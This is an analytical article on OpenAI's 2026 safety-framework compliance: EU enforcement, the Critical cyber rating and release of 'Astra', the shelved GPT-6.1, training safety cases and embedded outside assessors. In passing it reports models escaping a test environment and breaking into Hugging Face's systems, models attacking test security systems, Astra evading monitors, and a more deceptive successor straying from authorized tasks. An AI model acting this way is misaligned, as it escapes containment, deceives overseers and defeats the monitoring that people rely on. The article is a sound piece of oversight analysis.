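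Even so, OpenAI initially decides what is "material", which models are its "most capable" and when it has "reasonable grounds" to reconsider a risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose meaning depends partly on companies' own criteria. Companies choose what counts as safe and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For updates, OpenAI could start by publishing how large a gain on each test it considers material.

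### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. On 31 July, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its safety practices in line with the EU framework. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August.

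Most of the public discussion of OpenAI's compliance has been about incident reports. Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

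OpenAI filed one serious incident report, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may not have required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future ones might not be. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes such incidents as the first test of how the EU enforces its rules.

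The same incidents could also require updates to Model Reports. Even a near miss can require an update if it materially undermines the developer's reasons for accepting a risk, so OpenAI might have to revise a report after an incident that was too minor to report separately. Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have published findings on whether OpenAI updates its reports when it should. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "as necessary".

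## The first Critical model and the planned rewrite, August to December 2026

OpenAI wrote its rules for Critical models before it had one. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI was already tightening its research security because other unreleased models had escaped a test environment weeks earlier and broken into Hugging Face's systems. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

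Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing down one of its own models because of cyber risk. Anthropic had dropped a similar commitment in February, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

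One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

OpenAI first ran automated tests, including ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have read about the flaws during training. The test also didn't require Astra to find flaws that nobody had reported.

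OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the test is labeled June–August 2026. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers did not know about. These are better evidence than the score, because Astra could not have learned about them from public reports.

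Experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a complete attack on the browser that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The automated and expert evidence support each other well. The newer test made memorization less likely, and the expert assessments showed that Astra could break into whole systems as well as solve prepared exercises. The evidence is weakest on the word "many" in the threshold, because OpenAI described successes against V8, one browser and one operating system and had to judge that Astra could do the same elsewhere. OpenAI also wrote that Astra works without a person guiding "each step", which is slightly less strict than the framework's "without human intervention". In both cases OpenAI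 made the more cautious judgment, as it had when rating ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The newer test will go out of date quickly. If OpenAI trains a later version of Astra on text from the autumn of 2026, that text may describe all 20 flaws, and OpenAI will need new ones. The test is also too short to measure small gains, since each flaw is worth 5 percentage points.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

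The 2025 framework is stricter about Critical models than about anything else. This table compares its text with what OpenAI did:

| 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller runs under stricter controls, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
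| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Isolated its test environments, encrypted copies of the model and required alignment tests before internal use |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Applied the April 2025 version |
| Release only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released the model on 3 September |

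OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, but never all of it. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 7 August, it also paused any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. A significant number of these activities were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said then that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", as Constantin reported. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

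Whether this counts as a halt depends on how strictly one reads the rule. It has no exception for smaller training runs or for activities that already meet new controls, so on a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a Critical standard. But a complete stop would also have interrupted work that made the model safer, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority when it moved work to the more secure systems.

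The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI announced this rating for Astra on the same day it declared the safeguards sufficient. On that reading, the required halt lasted no time. A company could always avoid a halt by waiting to confirm the rating until its safeguards were ready. The framework partly prevents this by also requiring additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI added safeguards on 7 August, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

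It is less clear that OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard. In its September announcement, it required its safeguards to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attack hardened targets, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These two broad requirements could be the beginning of a standard, but OpenAI gave no scores that a later model would have to reach. It may have set some internally, since the framework doesn't require it to publish them.

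The safeguards improved with Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't include the effect of OpenAI's other protections. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

OpenAI's evidence about misalignment is harder to interpret. The company gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulation to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But a model that rarely misbehaves can still pass every test. If it misbehaved 3% of the time, for example, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests. In another simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious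 misbehavior about half as many times as Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, but found that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when told to.

OpenAI accepted in Astra's card that the model's cyber capabilities and autonomy together required safeguards for internal use, and so avoided the argument it had over GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI now tests the alignment of Astra models before its staff can use them, and restricts their use at first before making them more widely available as coding agents. This partly closes the gap in the 2025 coverage rule for internal agents that improve in small steps.

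### Updates to a Critical model

Critical is the highest level in the framework, so an update to Astra can't cross another cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI should have a Safeguards Report that addresses Astra's cyber risks. A new frontier model still needs an assessment, whatever the rating of the model it is based on. For a smaller update, the main questions are whether the existing reports still apply and whether the model could reach a new threshold in biology or self-improvement.

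OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in the month it was published. On 9 September, it explained which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. This was useful because readers might otherwise have read too much into a row of perfect scores.

On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, because it had run them with the wrong configuration. That mistake didn't concern a Tracked Category, but the same kind of error in a hacking test could change a rating. OpenAI had also updated some of its alignment tests, so it published Astra's results on the new versions. This is the right way to change a test, because later models can then be compared with Astra.

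The comparison scores for older models are less helpful because, as OpenAI warns, they may come from later versions of those models. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore not describe the model as first released, and a reader would need that original version's score on the same test to add up the gains from a series of updates.

On 29 September, the company added an appendix on dots, a product made up of always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described them as "built on existing model and agent capabilities", which suggests that the Capabilities Report still applied. The Safeguards Report may not have, because an always-on agent has more chances to do harm and its user may be watching less closely. If that report no longer applied, OpenAI had to assess dots as a new deployment.

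By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

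This is the best example so far of OpenAI catching a bad update before release. A check only for gains in dangerous capabilities might have let the model through, since its parent was already Critical. But OpenAI had justified releasing GPT-6 Astra partly because it was better aligned than its predecessor, and a successor that behaved worse would have undermined that case even if it was no better at hacking. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode in 2025 to block launches over bad behavior.

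The public learned much less about GPT-6.1 than about the models OpenAI released. OpenAI promises in the framework to publish results for major deployments, but it doesn't have to report on a model it decides not to deploy. Yet the results of the tests GPT-6.1 failed would be especially useful for understanding how an update can go wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases. GPT-6.2 needed a full assessment under the framework because it was a new frontier model. Better scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed would be encouraging, but they would not prove that OpenAI had fixed the cause of the problem, because it might have trained the new model on situations so similar to the tests that the model learned how to pass them. Tests built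 after training, which OpenAI had begun to identify in the Astra card, are the best way to tell.

### The planned rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. It wanted the new version to suit more capable models and the settings where they work, and intended to involve outside organizations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023, although OpenAI had substantially revised it in April 2025.

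OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. If it hasn't, the company issued its first Critical rating, shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 under rules it had already called too narrow.

It did publish guidelines for part of the problem on 28 September. They concern safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risks of an activity are acceptable. OpenAI called them an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how a review would work:

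1. The training team writes a safety case before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
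4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected training.

The individual veto is a major change from the 2025 framework, which gives the Safety Advisory Group only an advisory role. It is close to what Mowshowitz had proposed since 2023, except that it applies to training runs, not releases, and everyone listed as holding one is an OpenAI executive. The safety case for a run would also count in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for that run, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would be able to see the case.

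These guidelines could suit frequent updates better than the 2025 coverage rule does. OpenAI makes many of its improvements through reinforcement learning, and it is much easier to tell whether a training run is about to start than whether an update has a "plausible chance" of crossing a threshold. But the guidelines would miss small updates that involve no frontier training run, and OpenAI would still have to define "frontier". OpenAI was reportedly still putting the recommendations into practice.

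On the same day as the guidelines, OpenAI also announced that it had paused training its latest models after more reports of agents behaving unexpectedly and gaining access to sensitive areas, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026).

OpenAI later proposed rules for the whole industry in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed capability limits. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left the exact limit open. One measure it suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. That would bring back a numerical trigger somewhat like the one OpenAI dropped in 2025. It would have a similar weakness, because a model can become much better at reasoning or hacking without predicting text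 much better. Using perplexity alongside other tests, as OpenAI proposed, would help with this.

### The Preparedness team and David Robinson

While OpenAI was assessing Astra, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's summary of the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

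OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to both accounts, OpenAI had divided the work by subject. They differ mainly over whether the result is still a team.

The 2025 framework doesn't mention a Preparedness team, so OpenAI could reorganize the team without breaking a rule. But if a different person is responsible for each category, nobody may consider the combined effect of a change that affects several. More training on code, for example, could make a model better at both hacking and AI research, while each person may see only a modest gain in their own category. Jain's position above all three leaders should reduce that risk, and the Safety Advisory Group still receives a single Capabilities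 Report.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). The delays to Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 support that last claim. But they don't fully address Robinson's criticism, because the framework relies on staff to report doubtful updates and on leaders to take their warnings seriously. His criticism deserves considerable weight because outsiders rely mostly on the safety reports he led.

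### Outside assessors inside the company

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles to guide assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

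OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November:

| Assessor | Main task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Examine the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
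| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with no payment |

The terms give the assessors some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavorable. Apollo can also explain publicly how its access limited its conclusions, a right it considers essential, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

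Even so, the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff who take part. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody forced it to, but thought it appeared to be retreating from the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed the program fell far short of the pledge.

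GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, offers a more specific standard. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disagreements. It also recommends that assessors cover alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' security controls and permissions. OpenAI's pilot includes alignment and monitoring, but none of its four main tasks focuses on security and permissions. The Apollo and Transluce projects also have fixed end dates, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

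The length of these projects is a problem when models change so often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 in about three months, which is less time than Apollo's pilot will take. By the time Apollo publishes its reports, OpenAI may have replaced the models they cover. Transluce's work could stay useful longer because it examines OpenAI's tests, which the company may reuse on many updates. METR's study of a training run could too, if it reveals problems that later versions inherit.

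Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include an update awaiting release, even though a warning would be most valuable then. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings unredacted, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. That gives the committee a source of information besides OpenAI's staff, which could make its power to halt a release much more useful.
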